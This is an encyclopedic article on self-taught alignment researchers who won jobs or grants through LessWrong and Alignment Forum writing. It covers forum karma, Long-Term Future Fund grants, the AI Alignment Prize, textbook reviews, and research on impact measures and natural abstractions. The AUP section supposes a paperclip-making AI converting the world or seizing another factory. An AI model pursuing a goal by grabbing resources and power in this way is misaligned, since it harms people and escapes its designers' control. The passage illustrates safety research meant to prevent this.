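# Self-Taught and Uncredentialed Researchers Who Entered AI Alignment Through Forum Writing

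## Forum writing as a substitute for credentials

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. As in most sciences, people usually enter the field with credentials such as a degree, a list of publications or a post at a known institution. Since about 2010, writing about alignment on two public websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, has been another way in. Employers or charitable funds have paid some writers who lacked one or more of these credentials to do research because of what they had written there.

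Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, set a precedent for working in it without credentials. He had no formal schooling beyond childhood, and *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer on the movement that grew up around LessWrong, calls him a "self-educated AI researcher".

Uncredentialed researchers also benefited from alignment being preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards. A university can test students in organic chemistry because chemists agree on what a chemist should know. Without similar agreement in alignment, nobody could write an equivalent exam, so funders had less reason to require formal credentials.

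### Three meanings of "uncredentialed"

People use "uncredentialed" to describe three different gaps. Some researchers have no degree. Others have a bachelor's or master's degree but no research doctorate, so no university has supervised and judged a long piece of their original work. Others, including some with doctorates in another science, have no training in machine learning. Among the people discussed here, a lack of machine-learning training is the most common gap.

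Forum writing can make up for a missing credential, but not for missing knowledge. How much a lack of formal training matters depends on the work. Someone who wants to run experiments on AI models will regularly need machine-learning training, while someone who does conceptual research, by argument and mathematics, may hardly notice the lack of it. John Wentworth, who left a job as a data scientist and became a grant-funded alignment researcher, wrote in a guide for newcomers, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), that the technical work probably needs graduate-level knowledge but that a PhD is "definitely not a formal requirement". Wentworth never went to graduate school, though by his own account his undergraduate courses looked much like a PhD program.

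### How the two forums work

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making, and his interest in AI drew in readers who shared it. Anyone can open an account in under 30 seconds, without a diploma, and submit a post on almost any subject. Moderators review every new post, as well as new users when they first post or comment. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, newcomers are expected to write a clear introduction and show some awareness of what others on the site have already argued, and the bar is particularly high for those who write about AI. Moderators also check whether a first post fits with the ideas in the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. They have had to revise their screening now that AI can write posts.

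Readers vote each post and comment up or down, producing a score called karma. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this" rather than "this is correct", and readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. A writer's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. According to LessWrong's FAQ, people with more karma cast heavier votes, so established members can outvote a larger number of new accounts. Posts with high scores stay near the top of the front page for longer. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

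The Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened in a trial version in July 2018 and officially that October, replacing an older site called the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. One nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs both it and LessWrong. The two share software, accounts and a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong too. Traffic in the other direction is restricted. Under the rules in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), only 50 to 100 members could post there without review. An outsider had two options:

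- Post on LessWrong and hope that a member, or an administrator, promotes the piece to the Alignment Forum. The author can then join the discussion of it there.
- Submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. Moderators decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they refuse. Meanwhile the piece is already up on LessWrong, and the moderators can use the reaction there in deciding.

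Membership in the Alignment Forum is by invitation, usually after a writer's LessWrong posts have repeatedly earned promotion. Several existing members should be excited about the person's work first, and a job in alignment is not enough. This leaves a lot to the moderators' judgment. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) is a public complaint from a co-author of summaries of 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, whom the moderators turned down after what the post calls "a long and opaque process".

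Promotion is probably better evidence than karma for judging an unknown writer, because it means that a member of a small group of researchers, or an administrator, thought the post worth their colleagues' time. Karma pools the reactions of everybody who read the post.

### Three ways to win a grant

Much of the money for people on this route came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that opened in 2017 and announced its closure in 2026. It was among the first to make small grants to individuals, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by one of its former managers. Oliver Habryka, another manager, also worked on LessWrong. Wentworth's guide summarises Habryka's rough model of how applicants for alignment research succeeded. Usually they needed one of these:

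1. A grant application which makes it clear that they understand the alignment problem and have a real research strategy.
2. A reference from somebody the fund's managers know and trust.
3. Visible online material that shows the same understanding and strategy as a good application would. LessWrong posts and comments are the central example.

The first route is open to everybody in principle, but Wentworth calls it rare and difficult because people write to the fund as if to an academic committee. Habryka wished that applicants would pretend they were writing him an email about their plans. A newcomer also has only one document to get this right, and no reader to point out what is unclear before the managers see it.

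The second way requires knowing people. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a 2019 discussion of the fund's grants, one forum writer who was about to apply reported having no references because they did not know many researchers. The writer suspected that people who post online are somewhat more isolated than average, because those with colleagues can get feedback by talking to them.

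The third needs an account and a great deal of time, but no introduction from anyone. It also makes the other two easier, since writers learn from comments which explanations work and slowly get to know people who could act as references. Once Wentworth had posted his ideas and the reasons behind them, an application took him about a day.

Wentworth was describing the fund from outside, as a successful applicant, and he labelled his advice as speculative and not endorsed by anyone there. The third way was also not the main one, at least in 2019. A participant in the conflict-of-interest discussion pointed out that most of the independent AI safety researchers funded in that year's April and August rounds had little or no online presence. One of the fund's managers replied that active online contributors were exciting applicants, but that few of them applied; some of the grantees had come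 through personal networking instead. Another commenter thought that people one meets at private research retreats were better, on average, than people who post on LessWrong, though nobody in the thread offered data on that.

### What a post can and cannot show

According to Wentworth, an applicant must be "legible", meaning that a stranger should be able to judge their plan and skill from their writing. He recommended starting with two questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs, adapted here to alignment: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people who can clearly answer both get paid. A post that answers them shows whether its author understands the problem. If it also explains the intuitions behind the plan, with examples and a sketch of how to test it, a reader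 can check the reasoning step by step.

Forum posts and comments let anyone see how an author responds when someone finds a flaw in their work, which a polished application cannot show. In 2018 Alex Turner, whose coursework and research at the time were on other subjects, proposed "whitelisting", a way to limit an AI system's side effects by specifying which kinds of change it may cause. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented that the worst flaw seemed to be "clinginess", roughly the tendency of such a system to interfere with changes that other people make. Turner then wrote a second post about how to overcome clinginess.

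A forum post doesn't show how long the work behind it took. In the same example, Turner later explained that the solution took about five hours of thought on a flight, then three to formalise and five more to make it look nice. The post would have looked the same after five months. Authors also choose what to publish, so readers don't see the projects they abandoned. A handful of good posts is therefore weak evidence of reliability, by which a funder means that the person will keep producing work for a year with nobody checking.

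Forum writing is also poor evidence of experimental skill, since an essay on how a future AI might misbehave doesn't show whether its author can get a training run to work. Comment threads show how someone argues in writing, but not whether they can take direction or finish a dull task for a colleague. Even the record of their arguments can be incomplete, because authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts.

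A good reference covers these things, which is presumably why funders continued to value references. These things also matter less to a funder than to an employer, because an independent researcher, who works without an employer and usually on savings or short grants, has no team to let down. Forum posts should therefore be better evidence for a grant than for a job.

Karma also doesn't settle how good a post is. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, once listed four of his own posts from most to least karma and said he would rank their insights in exactly the opposite order. One reader who had upvoted three of the four explained that the remaining one gave advice while the others set out concepts, and that concepts are easier to endorse.

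### The AI Alignment Prize

A prize avoids some of these difficulties because it pays for existing work, so the funder doesn't have to predict anything about the author. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced a $5,000 prize on LessWrong that November for new ideas about AI alignment posted publicly before the end of the year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it and had the final say. Entries could be any length, judging was openly subjective, and entrants didn't need a degree or affiliation. The prize ran for four rounds.

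| Round | Deadline | Entries | Paid | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000); Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld ($2,000 each) |
| 2 | March 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000 jointly); Garrabrant ($4,000); Stuart Armstrong ($3,000); Kosoy ($2,000); Alex Zhu ($1,000) |
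| 3 | June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | Kosoy ($7,500); Alex Turner ($2,500) |
| 4 | December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Turner ($7,500); Abram Demski and Garrabrant ($7,500 jointly); Ryan Carey and Wei Dai ($2,500 each) |

That makes $60,000. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* page gives the total as $50,000, but the rounds it lists add up to the higher figure.)

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize reached outsiders. In the comments on *Announcement AI Alignment Prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), one reader reported having started to put real effort into alignment because of the prize. The money had little to do with it. The reader guessed that amateurs took the contest as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. Another reader had not realised that a blog post could count as an entry.

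Most of the money, however, went to people who already had a position. The announcements for the first two rounds gave the winners' affiliations, and the three marked "unaffiliated" (Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu) received $5,000 of the $30,000 awarded. Over all four rounds, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Demski, who were all at MIRI around that time, won $28,000 between them. Garrabrant and Kosoy were already known in the field, but the contest did help some of their work along. Garrabrant's first winning post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and Kosoy thought the prize had at least sped up the research agenda that won the third round.

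In a comment on *Announcement AI Alignment Prize round 2 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), one reader objected to rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way when the round opened. Christiano answered that he wanted a world in which good alignment work reliably gets money, and that a rule against paying for work that would have happened anyway would push every winner to pretend they wouldn't have done the work without the prize.

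By the third round, entries to the AI Alignment Prize had fallen by two-thirds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) blamed the short deadline and allowed more time for the fourth round. It drew even fewer entries, and they then closed the prize. In the comments on *Announcement AI Alignment Prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), one of the organisers conceded that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Turner suspected that some early entrants gave up after seeing how polished the winning posts were, since he had felt that way himself in the second round. Another commenter observed that every winner seemed to work on alignment full time, or at least to have the financial support to do so. Turner replied that he had developed whitelisting in his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week.

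Turner is the clearest case of the prize going to someone who was still entering the field. After reading his account, one participant in the thread concluded that a contest did not suit beginners, because they need gradual rewards, and suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

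## Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Alex Turner, who studied in public

Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares each learned a subject in front of LessWrong's readers and found paid work afterwards, some years before Turner did the same. Both went on to run MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Muehlhauser had no degree, Soares had two bachelor's degrees but no research degree, and Turner was partway through a doctorate in computer science.

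### Luke Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser studied psychology at university but never took a degree. Danaylov (2012), in *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists this among the criticisms of him that the two discussed in an interview. Muehlhauser explained in a conversation published by MIRI (2011) that he learned "better and faster as an autodidact". He worked through science and philosophy one field at a time, kept a blog, and hosted a podcast where he interviewed philosophers and scientists about their work. He also wrote articles for LessWrong, many of them very popular. They quickly earned him more than 10,000 karma points, which first brought him to MIRI's attention.

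Muehlhauser recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had assumed he "wasn't special enough" to apply even for an unpaid visiting fellowship. Louie Helm, a former fellow, talked him into it over Skype. Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011. The institute hired only people who had already done a good deal of volunteer work for it, so he spent the next few months volunteering. He helped organise and teach a one-week rationality camp, wrote dozens of LessWrong articles on rationality and metaethics, and spent over a hundred hours on the institute's first strategic plan. The board hired him as a research fellow on September 1, 2011, and made him executive director before the end of the year, within nine months of his first contact with the institute. The institute had eight full-time staff at the time, who cost $368,000 a year in total.

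Muehlhauser's posts had shown that he could learn an unfamiliar literature and explain it to others. He did the same in his first contribution as a researcher, summarising recent findings in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value to choices, for colleagues who did not know them. The posts did not show mathematical ability, which the institute wanted most. Muehlhauser said in the MIRI interview that when programmers offered to help, the institute told them it needed mathematicians. It had hired him for a different skill, and within four months it moved him from research to management.

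When Muehlhauser, the new director, invited questions, one LessWrong reader asked whether it would look bad to be led by somebody who had just been an intern. He replied that the institute had no "pay your dues" requirement. Another reader asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser said he had once shared that worry. In March 2011, before he was even an intern, he had argued on LessWrong that the institute should publish in mainstream journals, partly because donors and other researchers would then take it more seriously. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. He now thought that journals delayed publication by four months to two years, that authors spent dozens of hours on revisions when they could have been working on new ideas, and that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway.

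These are fair complaints about the cost of journals, but they leave out the main reason for having them, which is that someone outside the organisation checks the work. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute needed to produce more research. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers had yet to be written, though their ideas were already worked out in blog posts, emails and conversations.

He ran the institute until June 2015. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, said he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's grantmaking side later became a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he has risen there from research analyst to managing director, and leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy. He also used to run its grants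 on US AI policy, but helped recruit someone to take them over, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

### Nate Soares

Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, had more formal training but had never formally studied mathematical logic, which MIRI's research relied on heavily at the time. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) described himself as a Google programmer with bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics. He had taken two mathematics courses outside the computer science department, multivariable calculus and real analysis.

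MIRI published a list of courses and textbooks for people who wanted to do its kind of research. Between August 11 and December 12, 2013, Soares read five textbooks in full and parts of two others, and studied several MIRI papers. He estimated that this took slightly less than 500 hours, mostly at 30 to 40 hours a week on top of his job.

He did the exercises, except those he thought tedious, and set the difficult ones aside for later. If he was still stuck when he came back to them, he restated the problem and everything relevant to it in his own words. This often didn't solve the problem, but it helped him find where he was confused, so he could ask a precise question on a mathematics help site. As soon as he finished a book he started the next, and he usually drafted a review of the finished one that Sunday. He edited the review on weekday mornings, then posted it on LessWrong. He also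 wrote summaries of two MIRI papers, and found that summarising kept him from glossing over things he had not understood.

The pace affected Soares's health and his job. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and he judged that his work at Google fell from "exemplary" to "good".

In December 2013 Soares attended a MIRI workshop on logic. MIRI had invited him for the first two days, with the option of staying longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein, another participant, find a result about "tiling agents", which are idealised AI systems that build successors. The mathematical problem is how such a system could justifiably trust a successor that reasons the way it does. MIRI then made him an unpaid research associate, and he kept his job. MIRI soon offered him a paid position, and he started full time on April 1, 2014.

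It is unclear how much the reviews contributed. MIRI (2014) said it hired Soares because he had worked through much of the course list in time for the workshop and had shown there that he could contribute in several ways, including writing. In a short talk that month, Muehlhauser introduced Soares and Fallenstein as two workshop participants from 2013. Neither MIRI's announcement nor the talk mentioned the reviews. Soares wrote only that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people". Most likely the reviews helped him get into the workshop, and his work there got him the job. If so, MIRI found both men through their public writing but watched them work in person before paying them.

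Soares soon justified the confidence placed in his ability. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, posted under his LessWrong username, So8res (2015), he counted a dozen papers from his first year or so, half of them with him as primary author. Six were part of MIRI's technical agenda, which set out the research problems it planned to work on. He became executive director on June 1, 2015. Muehlhauser's reasons for choosing him included his "ability to rapidly acquire new skills", which studying in public is especially well suited to show.

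Soares and Yudkowsky eventually lost hope in the research directions they had been most optimistic about. Soares is now MIRI's president, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the *Nate Soares* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the book argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would very likely kill everyone, and that preventing this will probably take international regulation.

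### Alex Turner and attainable utility preservation

Turner took up the same method about four years later. His review of the textbook *Naïve Set Theory*, posted in February 2018, links to Soares's account of his studies. Turner went on to review many mathematics books on LessWrong, and early on he asked readers what he should study.

Turner started trying research before he had finished the reading. In the summer of 2018 he replaced whitelisting with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs no list of permitted changes. His application to the Long-Term Future Fund described the problem with a standard thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would convert the whole world into them if it could. He wanted an equation that captures what it means for an agent to change its environment, so that an AI limited by it would make only a few thousand paperclips.

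AUP measures impact by what happens to the agent's own options. Suppose that, besides its real task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals. Nobody needs to want these goals achieved; they serve only as a measuring instrument. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could do at each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. Any difference counts as impact, and the agent loses reward for it. In a simple form, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes:

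R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The designer chooses λ, which sets how heavily impact counts against the task.

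In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room with a crate in the way. It can push the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly slower path around it. Each route counts as a single action, and the robot has two auxiliary goals: to stand by the door, and to have the crate on a mat in the middle of the room. The numbers in this example are invented, and λ is set to 1.

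| Action | Task reward | Q for the door | Q for the mat | Impact | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Walk around the crate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

An ordinary robot would push the crate, since pushing scores 1.0 and walking around scores 0.9. A robot with AUP walks around, although nobody told it to leave crates alone. The result depends on λ. At 0.1, pushing scores 0.92 and walking around 0.89, so the robot pushes the crate. At 10, both routes score below zero, so it stands still.

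The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as much as losses. A paperclip-making AI that seized a second factory would become better at achieving almost any goal, so it would receive a large penalty. This is how AUP is supposed to stop it at a few thousand paperclips. The method assumes that doing nothing is a safe baseline, which it would not be for an AI already driving a car.

### The 2019 grant

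Turner was a third-year PhD student supporting himself as a teaching assistant when he applied to the fund. He asked for one or more trimesters of support so he could spend that time on alignment. He planned to produce publishable work for his thesis and to think about two of MIRI's research problems, corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and mild optimization (pursuing a goal without going to extremes). The fund gave him $30,000.

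Habryka, who recommended the grant, explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report. He liked how Turner had entered the field. Turner had reviewed textbooks in public, asked for advice on what to read, and started on important sub-problems long before he had covered the mathematics that people usually recommend first. He had written his ideas up clearly, sought criticism early, and "quite quickly" made new contributions to research on impact measures, recently in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and so was not a neutral judge, wanted many other people to follow the same path.

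Habryka was much less keen on the research. He thought it very unlikely that impact measures would lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not of the research direction. But other researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work, and he mostly deferred to them. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant without their support, or at least not one so large.

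Habryka based the funding on his judgment of Turner as a person, but he still needed opinions of the work because, he explained, a capable person can do harm in a small field. He worried that Turner's research might draw attention away from approaches he thought more promising, and might bring in philosophical assumptions he found dubious. From his judgment of Turner, he could tell that the work would probably be competent, but not whether it would benefit the field.

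Judging the work was harder, because the experts disagreed. If Habryka had consulted only the researchers who shared his doubts, the same posts might have earned Turner nothing. He did not say who the supporters were or what they saw in the work, so readers of his report could not weigh their reasons. Turner had an unusually good public record, including two AI Alignment Prize awards as well as the reviews, but judging his work still required something very like a reference.

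Turner's later career mostly supports the decision to bet on him rather than on AUP. MATS's *Alex Turner*, a profile from a training programme where he has supervised research, credits him with proving a set of theorems about power-seeking and helping to develop "shard theory", an account of how people form their values. It also says that his research there introduced steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. Shard theory and steering vectors are very different from a penalty on side effects, and a funder who had judged only AUP could not have foreseen them. The power-seeking theorems are closer to AUP. They concern an agent's ability to achieve many different goals, which AUP tries to hold steady, so the direction that Habryka doubted did lead to further results for Turner.

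Turner became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He resigned in 2026 after Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner described months of campaigning inside the company, first against its cloud sales to parts of the Department of Homeland Security and then against the military deal. In October he told a summit that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years and urged companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

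### Textbook reviews as evidence of ability

Soares and Turner both reviewed textbooks. A textbook review lets a stranger demonstrate ability on material, such as linear algebra, where other people can tell right from wrong. An employer might prefer an original idea, but in a preparadigmatic field experts disagree about whether an original idea is any good, as they did about AUP.

Studying in public demonstrates effort. Soares spent 500 hours on seven books, or about 70 hours a book, and few people would spend that long on mathematical logic to impress a small nonprofit. The dates on the posts also show how fast the writer is working and whether they keep it up. A series of good reviews across several subjects is better evidence that the writer can learn than a single good review, which might come from somebody who already knew the subject.

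Reviews also expose errors that a university transcript, which gives only grades, would not. A reviewer who explains a theorem in their own words shows how they understand it, so someone who knows the subject can find a mistake in a few minutes and post a correction. This helps self-taught reviewers, who have no teacher to catch their misunderstandings. Soares added that stating your goals publicly "helps to stop you from giving up".

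All this depends on knowledgeable readers leaving comments. One admirer of Soares wrote under his account that they had not felt qualified to comment on many of his other posts, sometimes because of the level of the material. A review that drew no corrections may be correct or may have had no competent readers, so an employer who can't check the mathematics personally learns little from the lack of corrections.

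Reviewers can also leave out the exercises they failed, and a fluent summary of the easy chapters may make it look as if they mastered the hard ones. *Should I Finish My Bachelor's Degree?*, a LessWrong essay defending self-study, concedes that some people have probably mistaken "consumer edutainment for production scholarship". Reviews are also weaker evidence of effort now that a language model can write a plausible one for a textbook its user has never opened.

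Even an honest and correct review shows only that someone can learn what is already known. Textbook writers choose exercises that can be solved with the methods in the chapter, but research problems may have no answer, and part of the skill is deciding which ones to attempt. MIRI saw Soares do research at the workshop. Turner developed AUP himself, and Habryka praised him for starting on it before he had finished studying. A newcomer who copied only the reviews would leave out the research that persuaded people.

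Not everyone can afford to study this way. Soares had a salary from Google and Turner had a teaching post, while Muehlhauser worked for months without pay. All three are known today because the method worked for them. Other people announced similar plans on LessWrong, including one who commented on Soares's account of his studies and was trying to follow at least part of his path, but nobody has counted how many of them found a job. In October 2019 a LessWrong user asked whether becoming a MIRI mathematician was harder than it had been in 2013.

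## John Wentworth, who became a grant-funded independent researcher

That same month, John Wentworth asked LessWrong's readers about funding for his research. He had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried a few things before settling on alignment and the theory of agency, the study of what makes something an agent that pursues goals. He had no graduate degree or institutional backing, but by late November he had a grant.

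Wentworth had already written a fair bit on LessWrong and worked on some problems about agency while he still had the job. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they wanted could reach the same point in a few months, but added that his own level in 2018 was "already well above zero".

The Long-Term Future Fund paid Wentworth $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for "embedded agency", the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Habryka (2019) explained that Wentworth had attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, where he proposed research directions that excited MIRI's researchers, and that several alignment researchers had vouched for him. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas "very actively" on the Alignment Forum, where several top researchers had replied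 in detail and with approval. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant.

Forum posts therefore counted for more in Wentworth's case than they had when MIRI hired Soares, but they were still not the only thing that counted. Wentworth also had references, and Habryka cited the replies to his posts as well. A writer whose posts nobody answered would have had much less to show Habryka. Wentworth later told newcomers that, of the three paths Habryka had described, visible writing was probably the main one for them. He published work from the grant as another series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*.

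### The terms in 2021

When Wentworth wrote his guide in November 2021, he was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He chose his own research agenda. Each grant application took him a day, and he usually had a decision in about a month. The fund's managers were complaining that they had too few good projects to spend money on.

All of this describes the past, because the Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth considered the best funder for this kind of work, has announced that it is closing.

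Even in 2021, some readers thought the guide made the life sound too attractive. One, who had once longed for the imagined lifestyle of an independent researcher, worried about people who felt the same longing but whose savings or family could not cover the financial risk. Wentworth received his first grant about a year after he quit. Steven Byrnes, who also commented, had kept his job and treated alignment as a hobby. A researcher in France mentioned that self-employed people there have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. He solved this by having a nonprofit receive his grants, do the paperwork and give him a proper contract.

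### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's best-known idea began as forum posts. People care about trees, cars and other people, and they do not think about these things as collections of atoms. An AI might divide up the world in some quite different way, and then its designers would struggle even to specify what they wanted from it. Wentworth suspects that it would not. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, made three claims:

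1. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

A sealed litre of air illustrates the first claim. It contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity, or about 1.4 × 10²³ in all. Suppose someone across the room wants to know how hard the air pushes on the walls of its container. Each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, and every collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where the molecules are heading, so nearly all of those numbers become useless for prediction almost at once.

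Collisions cannot change the number of molecules, the volume of the container or the total energy, which fixes the temperature. These three quantities are enough. For 0.04 moles of air at 300 kelvin in 0.001 cubic metres, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives:

P = (0.04 × 8.314 × 300) / 0.001 ≈ 100,000 pascals

That is about normal atmospheric pressure. The person across the room can ignore everything else about the molecules. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to how far the gear has turned.

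In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides for a talk, Wentworth gave figures for how quickly the useful information runs out. He listed the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how much of the variables' shared variation lies along each independent direction. The first four were 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. When the values fall that steeply, one or two numbers carry nearly all the useful information.

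If all three claims are true, an AI that has learned about the world will already contain something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and its designers can refer to that concept when they tell it what to do. Wentworth planned to test the claims by simulating physical systems in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether AI models trained on those systems had learned the same summaries. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool for finding the natural concepts in any environment.

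The third claim is the most doubtful. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguished useful abstractions from unique ones. Simple summaries can be useful, as they are in science, but alignment becomes much easier only if an AI and its designers arrive at the same ones. The commenter thought competing schools within a science count against this convergence, since their members study the same phenomena with different concepts.

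Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when two minds must share a concept. They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. She has one exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

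Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that, once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. H is the remaining uncertainty, and ε is a small allowance for error, which is zero in the exact case.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and each batch is one observation. The table compares two possible latents for the coin with the temperature of a gas, where the observations are two widely separated portions of the gas.

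| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes: given the bias, the batches are independent | Only roughly: 1,000 flips fix the bias to within about three percentage points |
| Which side came up more often | No: 900 heads in one batch still suggests about 900 in the other | Nearly: if every bias is equally likely at the start, the batches agree about 98% of the time |
| The temperature of the gas | Yes | Yes |

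Only the temperature is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it. His latent must also satisfy mediation, so it contains any information that the two observations share. Alice can read her latent off either observation, so hers consists of shared information. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines hers only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

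The theorem covers less than the hypothesis does. It applies only if Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide what they see into the same two observations. For many pairs of observations, no natural latent exists. Researchers would have to find out by measurement whether "tree" or "honesty" is a natural latent.

### Whether an immature field suits independent researchers

Wentworth thought alignment was unusually well suited to independent researchers because the field was preparadigmatic. Part of the work was finding better ways to frame the problems, and in his view people committed to the strategy of an existing organisation or senior researcher were badly placed to do that. An independent researcher could decide from scratch which problems mattered and which tools to use.

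He compared the situation with optics before Newton, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described it. Each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which experiments to rely on, and often wrote as much to address rival schools as to describe nature. Wentworth accepted that alignment researchers would also have to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions to people who did not share them.

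This is a good argument for the field to have some independent researchers, but a weaker argument for any particular newcomer to go independent, since most people who are free to invent a framework will not invent a good one. Part of the argument is also out of date. A year before the release of ChatGPT, Wentworth called alignment largely "a problem which hasn't happened yet, on technology which hasn't been invented yet". Researchers can now experiment on very capable models, and colleagues and computing power probably help more with that work than freedom from somebody else's agenda.

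One commenter agreed that many people considered the field preparadigmatic, but wanted to change that by working on concrete technical problems until AI safety became an ordinary academic subject. The commenter feared that people would spend too long on research agendas and get little done, and knew of established researchers in another field who stayed away because they found progress hard to measure. The commenter also thought that working alone was slow, because research intuition takes time to develop and "supervision makes everything so much easier", and suggested finding a good supervisor in a neighbouring subject who was happy for a student to work on safety.

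Some of the people who funded independent researchers had similar worries. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report, fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Another manager was most worried that such researchers would drift away from the field's actual concerns. They also get little feedback, and their work may go unread because no organisation circulates it. This manager suggested they share more unfinished work, which forum posts make easy.

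In a later LessWrong discussion, Wentworth said he would prefer no funding for alignment to government funding. He expected politicians to defer to whoever passed for an expert, so that people doing useless work would soon dominate the field. He argued that alignment has nothing like medicine's clinical trials to show which ideas work. A critic answered that universities support plenty of specialised research that politicians do not understand, and that Wentworth's own work would fit in well there. The critic cited France, which has many secure, publicly funded posts and an outsized share of Fields Medals in mathematics.

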